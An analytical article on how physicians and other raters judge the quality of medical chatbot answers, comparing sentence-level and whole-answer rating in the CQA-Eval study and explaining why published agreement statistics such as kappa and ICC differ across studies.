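A rater who checks an answer one sentence at a time may overlook the answer as a whole. *CQA-Eval*, first posted in October 2025 as *LongQAEval*, tests whether to rate single sentences or whole answers. Physicians rated answers both ways, and the researchers compared how well the physicians agreed with one another under each method.

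The idea came from research on summaries. In *LongEval*, Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023) had three people check each of 120 long summaries against the original text. When raters gave each summary a single score out of 100, the standard deviation between their scores averaged 14.0 points. When raters marked each clause as faithful or not, and the researchers averaged the marks, it fell to 7.8.

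Part of that fall comes from averaging, since two raters can object to different clauses and still end up with the same average. The largest fall, from 18.5 to 6.8, was for summaries of short stories, where the single scores came from an earlier study with different raters. Even so, the method looked promising enough to try on medical answers.

### The questions, answers and raters

The abstract of *CQA-Eval* mentions 300 patient questions, but these must be 300 question-answer pairs, because the questions come from *K-QA*, which has physicians' answers to only 201. The experiment most likely used 100 questions, each answered by a physician and by two models that are now outdated, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B.

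The physicians who wrote the answers for *K-QA* were unusually careful. They spent about 400 hours on the 201 answers, or about two hours each, and could consult medical references.

Six raters with medical qualifications, hired through the freelancing website Upwork for $25 an hour, judged the answers. The researchers assigned ratings at random to the whole-answer or the sentence method, and every rater used both. On a five-point scale from "disagree" to "agree", they rated three qualities:

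- **Correctness:** the answer fits current medical knowledge, is as certain as the evidence allows and doesn't contradict itself.
- **Relevance:** the answer deals with everything the patient asked and contains nothing unrelated.
- **Communicating risks:** the answer explains risks in clear language and covers all potential consequences.

The researchers later reduced the five-point scale to three points. For the sentence method, they also combined the ratings into a pass or fail for the whole answer. An answer failed on correctness if any sentence was incorrect, but it passed on relevance or on risks if at least one sentence was good.

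### Agreement rose for correctness and fell for relevance

The table shows Randolph's kappa, the measure that the Med-PaLM 2 study also used:

| Quality | Whole answer | Each sentence | Sentences combined into pass or fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicating risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

With this measure, chance agreement depends only on the number of categories, so how often raters agreed is easy to calculate. On correctness, they gave the same rating on a three-point scale to about 83% of whole answers and 93% of sentences. On relevance, they agreed on about 81% of whole answers but only 55% of sentences.

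One reason for the gain on correctness is that a single grade has to cover both correct and incorrect sentences. Suppose five of an answer's six sentences are right and the sixth gives a wrong dose. One rater might "partially agree" that the answer is correct and another might "disagree", although both noticed the same error. Raters who grade each sentence don't have to decide how much one error should count against the rest.

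However, Randolph's kappa can be high simply because faults are rare, as in the Med-PaLM 2 study. With the sentence method, the average correctness scores were 0.98 for GPT-4's answers, 0.93 for Llama's and 0.99 for those written by physicians. If these are the shares of answers that passed, about 97% passed overall. Raters who passed answers at random at that rate would have a kappa of about 0.87. The actual kappa was 0.88, which is almost no evidence that the physicians rating the answers agreed on which ones were wrong.

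### Why relevance needs the whole answer

Raters agreed less on relevance when they rated single sentences, because a sentence often makes sense only alongside the others in the answer. One patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, was like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. A sentence explaining that Accutane is not an antibiotic answers only half of her question. The definition of relevance requires an answer to address everything the patient asked, so one rater could reasonably mark the sentence down while another accepted it. One of the six raters called single sentences "kind of tricky" for this reason.

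Agreement on relevance is still surprisingly poor when the ratings are reduced to pass or fail. Kappa is 0.29, which means that raters disagreed about 35% of the time. Since one relevant sentence was enough for a pass, each disagreement involved a rater who had found no relevant sentence. It is hard to believe that these answers to simple health questions contained nothing relevant, so some raters probably expected each sentence to answer the whole question by itself.

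### Risks that an answer doesn't mention

Neither method worked well for risks. CQA-Eval calls the whole-answer figure "binary" in one place but describes a three-point scale elsewhere. If it is binary, raters agreed 62% of the time on whole answers, 62% on sentences and 64% on the combined verdicts. The kappas would then differ almost entirely because of the number of categories.

The researchers suggest that the difficulty lies in the task. To judge whether an answer explains the risks, a rater has to think, unprompted, of what it should have mentioned. Raters may also disagree about whether a question calls for a warning. An answer about Accutane and pregnancy needs one because the drug can cause severe birth defects, but the need is less clear when a patient only asks what causes ringworm.

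The researchers propose a checklist of risks for future work, which might help. They already had something close to one, because *K-QA*'s doctors had marked 892 statements as "Must Have", about four per answer. Raters could have looked for each of those statements instead of imagining what was missing.

### The same rater, twice

Each rater also judged six of the answers at both the start and the end of the study. The table shows how often they gave the same rating again:

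| Quality | Whole answer | Sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 97.2% | 86.4% |
| Relevance | 86.1% | 63.9% |
| Communicating risks | 47.2% | 66.7% |

For correctness, raters agreed with each other more when they rated sentences, but repeated their own judgements more when they rated whole answers. The whole-answer percentages are consistent with 35, 31 and 17 of 36 repeated ratings, so a few different ratings would change them a lot. The researchers found no statistically significant differences.

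Raters changed their own whole-answer judgement of risks more than half the time, so they were unlikely to match a colleague's very often. When two physicians rate the risks of an answer differently, they may not hold different medical opinions.

### Time and effort

Raters took an average of 460 seconds to rate an answer sentence by sentence and 239 seconds to rate it as a whole. At $25 an hour, that is about $3.20 and $1.70 per answer. They found whole answers easier to rate but were equally confident in both kinds of rating. In a survey at the end, they described the sentence method as more demanding but less frustrating, and felt slightly more successful at it. There were only six raters, so these preferences are only a rough guide.

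### Short answers did better sentence by sentence

The choice of method also changed who came out ahead. The scores run from 0 to 1, and each cell gives the whole-answer score first and the sentence score second:

| Quality | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 405B | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.92 → 0.98 | 0.93 → 0.93 | 0.78 → 0.99 |
| Relevance | 0.91 → 0.79 | 0.94 → 0.74 | 0.70 → 0.64 |
| Communicating risks | 0.20 → 0.31 | 0.38 → 0.31 | 0.03 → 0.29 |

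The physicians ranked clearly last on correctness when raters judged whole answers, but first when they judged single sentences. The physicians' answers were shorter than the models', and the researchers suspect that raters who saw a whole answer mistook length and detail for accuracy. If so, sentence ratings would be fairer, since raters judge one statement at a time and can't be swayed by the number of statements.

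Some raters may also have marked short answers down because the answers left something out, an explanation less favorable to the sentence method. The study doesn't define omissions as errors of correctness, but a rater deciding whether an answer meets a reference has to count them, and the sentence method has no place to record them. In the anaphylaxis example, the answer that only says to call an ambulance would get a perfect correctness score.

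When *K-QA* published the same collection of questions in early 2024, the best model tested covered only 67.7% of the "Must Have" statements, according to an automatic check. So an answer can be correct in nearly every sentence and still omit about a third of what doctors consider essential.

The physicians' jump from 0.03 to 0.29 on risks probably has a simpler cause, which is that the standard changed along with the method. If the sentence scores use the pass-or-fail rule, one sentence about a risk was enough to pass, whereas a whole answer had to cover all potential consequences.

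### What merging "agree" and "partially agree" costs

The researchers reduced the five-point scale to three points by merging "agree" with "partially agree" and combining the two kinds of disagreement. They thought the finer distinctions added variability but no value. This is reasonable if the goal is only to learn whether physicians think an answer is broadly right.

Merging "partially agree" with "agree" is a serious loss for anyone who needs a category for incomplete answers, because a rater would naturally choose "partially agree" for an answer that is correct but incomplete. After the merger, that answer gets the same score as a complete one. The score wouldn't change if a model revised the answer to add a missing warning, or if a revision removed a warning and moved the answer from "agree" to "partially agree".

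The disagreements that disappear are useful too. If two physicians often split between "agree" and "partially agree", they can't reliably tell complete answers from incomplete ones, and a study of incomplete answers has to report that.

One of the sources they cite for merging, Artstein and Poesio's survey *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, also argues that weighted measures, which need no merging, may suit many rating tasks better, although their values are harder to interpret. *BanTMedQA* (2026), a test in Bangla, used a weighted measure with a five-point scale. Its two doctors had a weighted kappa of 0.76, gave the same grade to 62.5% of answers and were within one grade on 93.8%. They were exactly one grade apart on nearly a third of the answers, a difference that weighted kappa hardly penalises. The 62.5% is therefore more useful for judging how consistently raters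 separate complete answers from incomplete ones.

### Rating only some of the sentences

Sentence rating would cost about the same as whole-answer rating if raters read only half the sentences. The researchers found a rank correlation above 0.8 between scores based on three sentences per answer and scores based on six. The three-sentence scores varied less between raters than whole-answer scores on correctness and risks, but slightly more on relevance.

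The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because the three sentences are among the six. Even if the ratings of an answer's sentences were unrelated, the average of three and the average of all six would have a correlation of about 0.71, the square root of one half. With a correlation just above 0.8, the other three sentences can still change the score considerably.

Krishna and colleagues have stronger evidence from their summaries. When raters judged half the clauses, their ranking of the summaries had a Kendall's tau of 0.89 with the ranking from all the clauses. Kendall's tau is another rank correlation, and by the same reasoning the overlap alone would produce about 0.5. They also took the sensible precaution of giving each rater a different random half, so that three raters together would read about seven eighths of a summary with no extra work.

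Rating only a sample of sentences is risky when judging a single medical answer, however well sampling preserves the rankings. If one sentence in a six-sentence answer contains a dangerous dose, a rater who reads three at random will miss it half the time. Three raters with separate random samples would all miss it one time in eight, even if each would recognise the error on sight. Sampling is a reasonable way to compare two models over hundreds of answers, but a poor way to decide whether a patient should see a particular answer.

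Raters who read every sentence can still miss errors. The researchers acknowledge that some errors, such as those in dosages, can depend on more than one sentence. A dose might be correct for one drug in an answer but wrong for the drug named in the previous sentence.

### GPT-4o as the judge

The researchers also gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-4o, a 2024 model. It agreed with the physicians on correctness and relevance about as well as they agreed with each other, and sometimes better, but its agreement with them on risks stayed low.

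Sentence-level instructions didn't consistently help the model. With three-point ratings, they raised its agreement with the physicians on correctness and risks but lowered it on relevance, much as they had for the physicians. With pass-or-fail verdicts, they lowered agreement on all three criteria. The researchers recommend using a model as a judge to supplement experts where they are scarce, not to replace them.

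Even that recommendation is based on an easy test. The researchers compared the model with the physicians' average rating, so, like HealthBench's graders, it had a simpler target than the physicians did. If about 97% of the answers passed on correctness, a program that passed every answer without reading it would get a Randolph's kappa of about 0.93, higher than the physicians' 0.88. A newer model would probably do better than GPT-4o, but these answers could hardly prove it, because so few of them contained errors.

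## How far raters agree, and why reported figures differ

In the CQA-Eval experiment, the same six physicians agreed well on one criterion and poorly on another. Published agreement figures vary even more between studies, from below zero to above 0.9. Some of this variation arises because some raters have an easier task or a clearer rubric, but much of it comes from which statistic the researchers calculated and how much the answers differed in quality.

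### From below zero to almost 0.9

Gerhardinger, Straub and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential Role of Large Language Models in Assisting Patients*, report some of the lowest figures for agreement. Eight clinicians with experience of emergency care rated answers to 15 common questions about when to go to hospital. ChatGPT 3.5, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.0 Pro, all now outdated, produced the answers in March 2025. The ICC was 0.054 for suitable length, 0.021 for completeness, −0.175 for empathy and −0.180 for clarity. A negative ICC means that scores for the same question were less alike than chance would produce.

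The design made low figures likely, because each of these ratings covered all three models' answers to a question. If two answers were clear and the third was confusing, one rater might go by the average and another by the worst. Judging three answers together also evens out the differences between questions, which tends to lower the ICC. The raters' opinions didn't differ widely, since 79% of the clarity ratings were "agree" or "strongly agree". The clinicians also graded each answer separately on a four-point scale. Agreement on those grades would have been a fairer test, but the researchers don't report it.

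Raters agreed much more closely in *Performance of large language models in postoperative hip fracture rehabilitation counseling* (Hu, Lai and colleagues, 2026). A specialist nurse and two senior trauma surgeons, each with more than 20 years of experience, judged 210 answers about recovery from hip surgery. The ICC for a single rater was between 0.829 and 0.884, depending on which aspect of the answer was rated, and Fleiss' kappa for whether an answer was safe was 0.855.

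These raters had several advantages. They rated one answer at a time and had a table of the content expected for each question. Each point on the accuracy scale had a written description, such as "partially accurate, with important limitations or omissions" for a 3. The emergency clinicians, by contrast, could only say how strongly they agreed that the content was complete.

Some of the agreement may not come from independent judgement. The raters discussed the answers to the first three questions together before scoring the rest alone. If the published figures include those 15 answers, they are slightly too high, although excluding the answers would probably lower an ICC of 0.83 by only about 0.01. The researchers warn that raters could probably recognise the chatbots by their formatting, so a shared opinion of one chatbot may have moved all three scores in the same direction.

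An ICC depends on how much the answers vary in quality as well as on how much error the raters make. If the variance in quality among the hip-fracture answers had been a tenth as large, with the same rater error, an ICC of 0.85 would have fallen to 0.085 / (0.085 + 0.15), or about 0.36. Equally careful raters can therefore get a much lower ICC when the answers are uniformly good than when their quality is mixed.

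Most other medical studies fall between these extremes. Kappa was 0.16 to 0.35 for the medical students who judged answers about hospital stays, about 0.37 for HealthBench's physicians, 0.51 for the Japanese physicians who applied whole lists of criteria, and 0.81 for the two bone cancer specialists. Ranking the raters by these numbers would be a mistake.

### One rater or the average of several

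Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, accuracy, empathy and information quality of six large language models*, had five clinicians rate 252 answers about diabetic kidney disease. Unlike many researchers, they published the ICC both for one rater and for the average of all five:

| Quality | One rater | Average of five |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.647 | 0.902 |
| Empathy | 0.552 | 0.860 |
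| Overall quality | 0.678 | 0.913 |
| DISCERN, a checklist for information about treatments | 0.841 | 0.963 |

Both columns come from the same ratings. Averaging the scores of n raters keeps the real differences between answers and divides the variance of the rating errors by n, so the second column follows from the first:

ICC of the average = n × ICC of one rater / (1 + (n − 1) × ICC of one rater)

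For accuracy, this gives 5 × 0.647 / (1 + 4 × 0.647) = 3.235 / 3.588, or 0.902.

This 0.902 is the reliability of the five kidney raters' average accuracy score. A single kidney rater's score was considerably less reliable than the hip-fracture study's 0.83 to 0.88, so comparing those figures with 0.902 would wrongly make it look as if the kidney raters agreed better. The single-rater value was also below 0.75, the lowest that Yu and colleagues treat as acceptable.

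The right figure depends on how people will use the ratings. Yu and colleagues compared chatbots using the average of the five scores, so the second column applies to their results. The first column is more relevant to a hospital that plans to have one doctor check each answer.

The formula also assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If all five worked from the same outdated guideline, they would make the same mistakes, and averaging their ratings would not remove them.

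Gerhardinger and colleagues don't state which kind of ICC they used, but two of their figures, −0.175 and −0.180, are too low for a single rater. When eight raters all rate 15 questions, the usual forms of the single-rater ICC can't fall below about −0.16, so the published figures are probably for the average of all eight. The figures for one rater would then lie between about −0.02 and 0.01. Even the average of eight clinicians' scores therefore gave almost no information about which questions had better answers.

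Researchers can average numerical scores from several raters, but they can't average labels such as "improved but not met" and "reduced and not met". They can take a majority vote, though three raters choosing among three labels may each pick a different one. It is therefore important to know how often two raters choose the same label.

### When almost every answer passes

In *Quality, readability, and clinical-risk signals of default public-interface LLM responses*, two vascular surgeons rated how well 110 answers followed guidelines, on a scale from 0 to 2. They gave the same score to 98.2% of the answers, but weighted kappa was only 0.491, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.02 to 1.

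The figures fit a simple table of counts:

| | Surgeon B: top score | Surgeon B: lower score |
|---|---|---|
| **Surgeon A: top score** | 107 | 1 |
| **Surgeon A: lower score** | 1 | 1 |

Each surgeon gave the top score to 108 of the 110 answers, so they would agree by chance on about 96.4% of them. Kappa is (0.982 − 0.964) / (1 − 0.964), or about 0.49 using the unrounded figures.

The interval is so wide because kappa depends on just three answers. If the surgeons had agreed on one more of the three, kappa would have been about 0.80, and if they had agreed on none, it would have been about −0.01. Gwet's AC1 for the actual ratings would be 0.98, but AC1 is always high when raters find faults this rarely. Neither statistic can show whether the surgeons would recognise a bad answer, because they saw so few bad answers.

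An anaesthetist later scored 25 of the answers independently and matched the final scores on 24. Kappa was 0.648, with an interval from 0 to 1. These figures imply that the anaesthetist marked down two answers to a question about managing blood thinners before surgery. One was the only answer of the 25 that had lost a point in the final scores, and the other had a perfect final score. This single disagreement is weak evidence that a specialist from another field may notice different faults.

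The vascular surgeons also scored each answer on whether it named an author, gave its sources, disclosed any interests and had a date. They gave the same score to only 89.1% of answers, yet kappa was 0.898. These scores were spread over more levels, so the surgeons would have agreed less often by chance.

A comparison of safety judgements in three studies shows the same effect. The percentages for agreement in the last two rows are estimates based on kappa and the share of unsafe answers:

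| Subject | Answers rated unsafe or risky | Pairs of raters agreeing | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vascular surgery | 2.7% | 98.2% | 0.49 |
| Hip fracture | 5.2% | About 98.5% | 0.86 |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 11.9% | About 97% | 0.85 |

The raters agreed almost equally often in all three, but kappa is much lower in the first, where faults were rarest.

The hip-fracture figure also has a weaker basis than the number of answers suggests. All 11 unsafe answers were to three questions. Five were to one question about getting out of bed, for which all five chatbots gave a general "good leg first" rule without enough warning about individual limits. A rater who considered this rule unsafe would mark down all five answers, so agreement on the 11 answers may amount to agreement on about three medical points.

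### When the judgement itself is hard

Uneven categories can't explain the low agreement that Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025) report in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*. They studied AI Consult, a tool at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi that used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to warn clinicians about possible mistakes. Physicians reviewed the records of 5,666 patient visits and scored four parts of each visit from 1 to 5, where a 1 or 2 meant a clinically meaningful error. Two physicians independently rated 1,387 of the visits:

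| Part of the visit | Kappa for whether there was an error | Scores within one point |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 0.260 | 77.8% |
| Tests | 0.285 | 66.0% |
| Diagnosis | 0.232 | 69.1% |
| Treatment | 0.223 | 67.1% |

The published results imply that the physicians found treatment errors in roughly half the visits, so chance agreement was about 50%. A kappa of 0.223 then means two physicians agreed about 61% of the time on whether the treatment contained an error.

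The percentages in the last column make agreement look higher than it is, because two people who picked scores at random would be within one point of each other 52% of the time. The measure also counts scores of 2 and 3 as agreement, although one of them means an error and the other doesn't.

The raters probably disagreed mainly because the task was difficult. There was no reference answer for each visit, and if a record didn't mention a symptom, the rater couldn't tell whether the clinician had failed to ask about it or failed to write it down. Only 29 of the 108 physicians on the panel were from Kenya. The others knew which resources the clinics had, but may have had different ideas of good care in that setting. Lack of training is not an obvious explanation, because the physicians had an example for every point on every scale, training by video call and frequent sessions where they could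 ask questions.

These figures come from records of visits rather than answers to questions, so they don't transfer directly. Raters can read a model's full answer, without having to guess what happened during a visit. However, raters judging open-ended advice about a patient without a reference answer have some of the same problems.

Despite the low agreement, Korom and colleagues found that clinicians who had the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. The raters didn't know which clinicians had it, so random disagreement would affect both groups and would tend to hide a difference rather than create one. Over thousands of visits, much of this disagreement averages out. The ratings can therefore be used to compare groups, even though one physician's rating of one visit is unreliable.

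### More labels, and labels for change

Extra categories give raters more ways to disagree. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, a study outside medicine, Davide and Collovà (2026) tested Minerva-7B, an Italian language model, on questions with false premises, such as how many people live in "London, capital of France". They altered the model's internal activity to suppress the false word, then had it answer 25 such questions again.

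Two people labelled each new answer as corrected, partly corrected, unchanged, degraded or already correct. They didn't know whether an answer came from this change or a control. They chose the same label for 68% of the 25 answers, and agreed on 84% when the only choice was between "corrected" and "not corrected".

The paper contains several kappas because an earlier round used a language model as one of the two raters:

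| Raters | Five labels | Corrected or not |
|---|---|---|
| A person and a language model | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Two people | 0.54 | 0.68 |

The paper gives kappa as 0.54 except in one sentence, which has 0.45, probably because someone swapped the digits. The data support 0.54. The final labels were 11 corrected, 5 partly corrected, 6 unchanged and 3 degraded, which implies chance agreement of about 0.31. With 68% observed agreement, kappa is (0.68 − 0.31) / (1 − 0.31), or 0.54.

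The language model did better on the simple choice and worse on the five labels, perhaps because it used only three of them, never choosing "degraded" or "already correct". But the researchers also changed the label "no regression" to "already correct" after the first round. Some had taken the old label to mean that the answer had got no worse. Part of the rise from 0.42 to 0.54 may therefore come from the clearer label rather than the change of rater.

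As in the invented table of 100 answers, the two people usually agreed on whether an answer was now right, but they agreed less often on whether a failed answer had improved, stayed the same or got worse. One counted 13 corrected answers and the other 11, and they disagreed on four, so they must have agreed that 10 were corrected and 11 were not. They gave the same one of the five labels to 17 answers, including the 10 corrected ones, so their labels matched on seven of the 11 answers that both considered not corrected.

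Davide and Collovà blame the rubric and base their main results on the simple choice. That is sensible, but 25 answers are too few to show that the simple choice was more reliable. A rough 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.68 runs from 0.4 to 0.97, which includes 0.54.

Kashani Motlagh and colleagues, also working outside medicine, report better agreement on three labels for change. Someone outside the research team checked the automated judge on 480 pairs of drafts and revisions. Each pair counted as a repair if a wrong draft became right, a harm if a right draft became wrong, and a tie otherwise. The person and the judge agreed on 94.5% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.78.

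This agreement was between one person and a language model, so it isn't evidence that two people would agree equally well. The person also marked each draft and each revision only as correct or incorrect. Those marks automatically determined the label for the pair, so the person never had to choose between the three labels.

Raters can make two simple judgements more easily than one complicated one, but the simple judgements don't let them record partial progress. The kappa of 0.78 therefore doesn't measure agreement on the distinction between "improved but not met" and "reduced and not met", which the Minerva raters found hardest.

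Ties can also conceal disagreement. The person and the judge agreed on 93.2% of the drafts and 91.6% of the revisions, both lower than their 94.5% agreement on the change. This is possible because the revision often repeats the draft. If the person accepts an answer both times and the judge rejects it both times, they disagree about both answers but agree on "tie". In a medical study, they would be counted as agreeing that revision made no difference, even though they disagreed about whether the patient got correct advice.

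### Who the raters are and what they rate

Even two figures for a quality with the same name may measure different things. Tam and colleagues sorted the qualities rated in 142 studies into 17 dimensions. They put omission under accuracy, but completeness under a separate dimension, comprehensiveness. An answer that leaves out an important warning could therefore lose marks for accuracy in one study and only for completeness in another.

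The studies compared here treat omissions differently. Hu and colleagues told raters to lower the accuracy score for important omissions, as did Yu and colleagues. The definition of correctness in CQA-Eval doesn't mention omissions, so its raters had one less possible source of disagreement. Tam and colleagues conclude that current human evaluation has gaps in reliability and in how far the results generalise.

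Yang, Ko and Woo (2026), in *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care*, reviewed 71 studies. They use "reliability" to mean how trustworthy a model's answers are, not how far raters agree. The raters were most often clinicians from a single specialty, usually in panels of five or fewer. Only studies of public health information, not those of clinical care, used panels that mixed different kinds of raters. Many researchers used five-point scales and wrote their own rubrics. Common limitations included the raters' subjectivity and the lack of standard measures.

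A small panel from one specialty may agree more than doctors in general would. Colleagues in the same field tend to have similar training and follow the same guidelines, so they probably share opinions and blind spots. The three hip-fracture raters all worked in orthopaedics, while the 108 physicians in the Penda study came from many specialties and countries. Part of the gap between their results may therefore come from the choice of raters rather than the difficulty of the task. Researchers could separate the two by having both kinds of panel rate the same answers.
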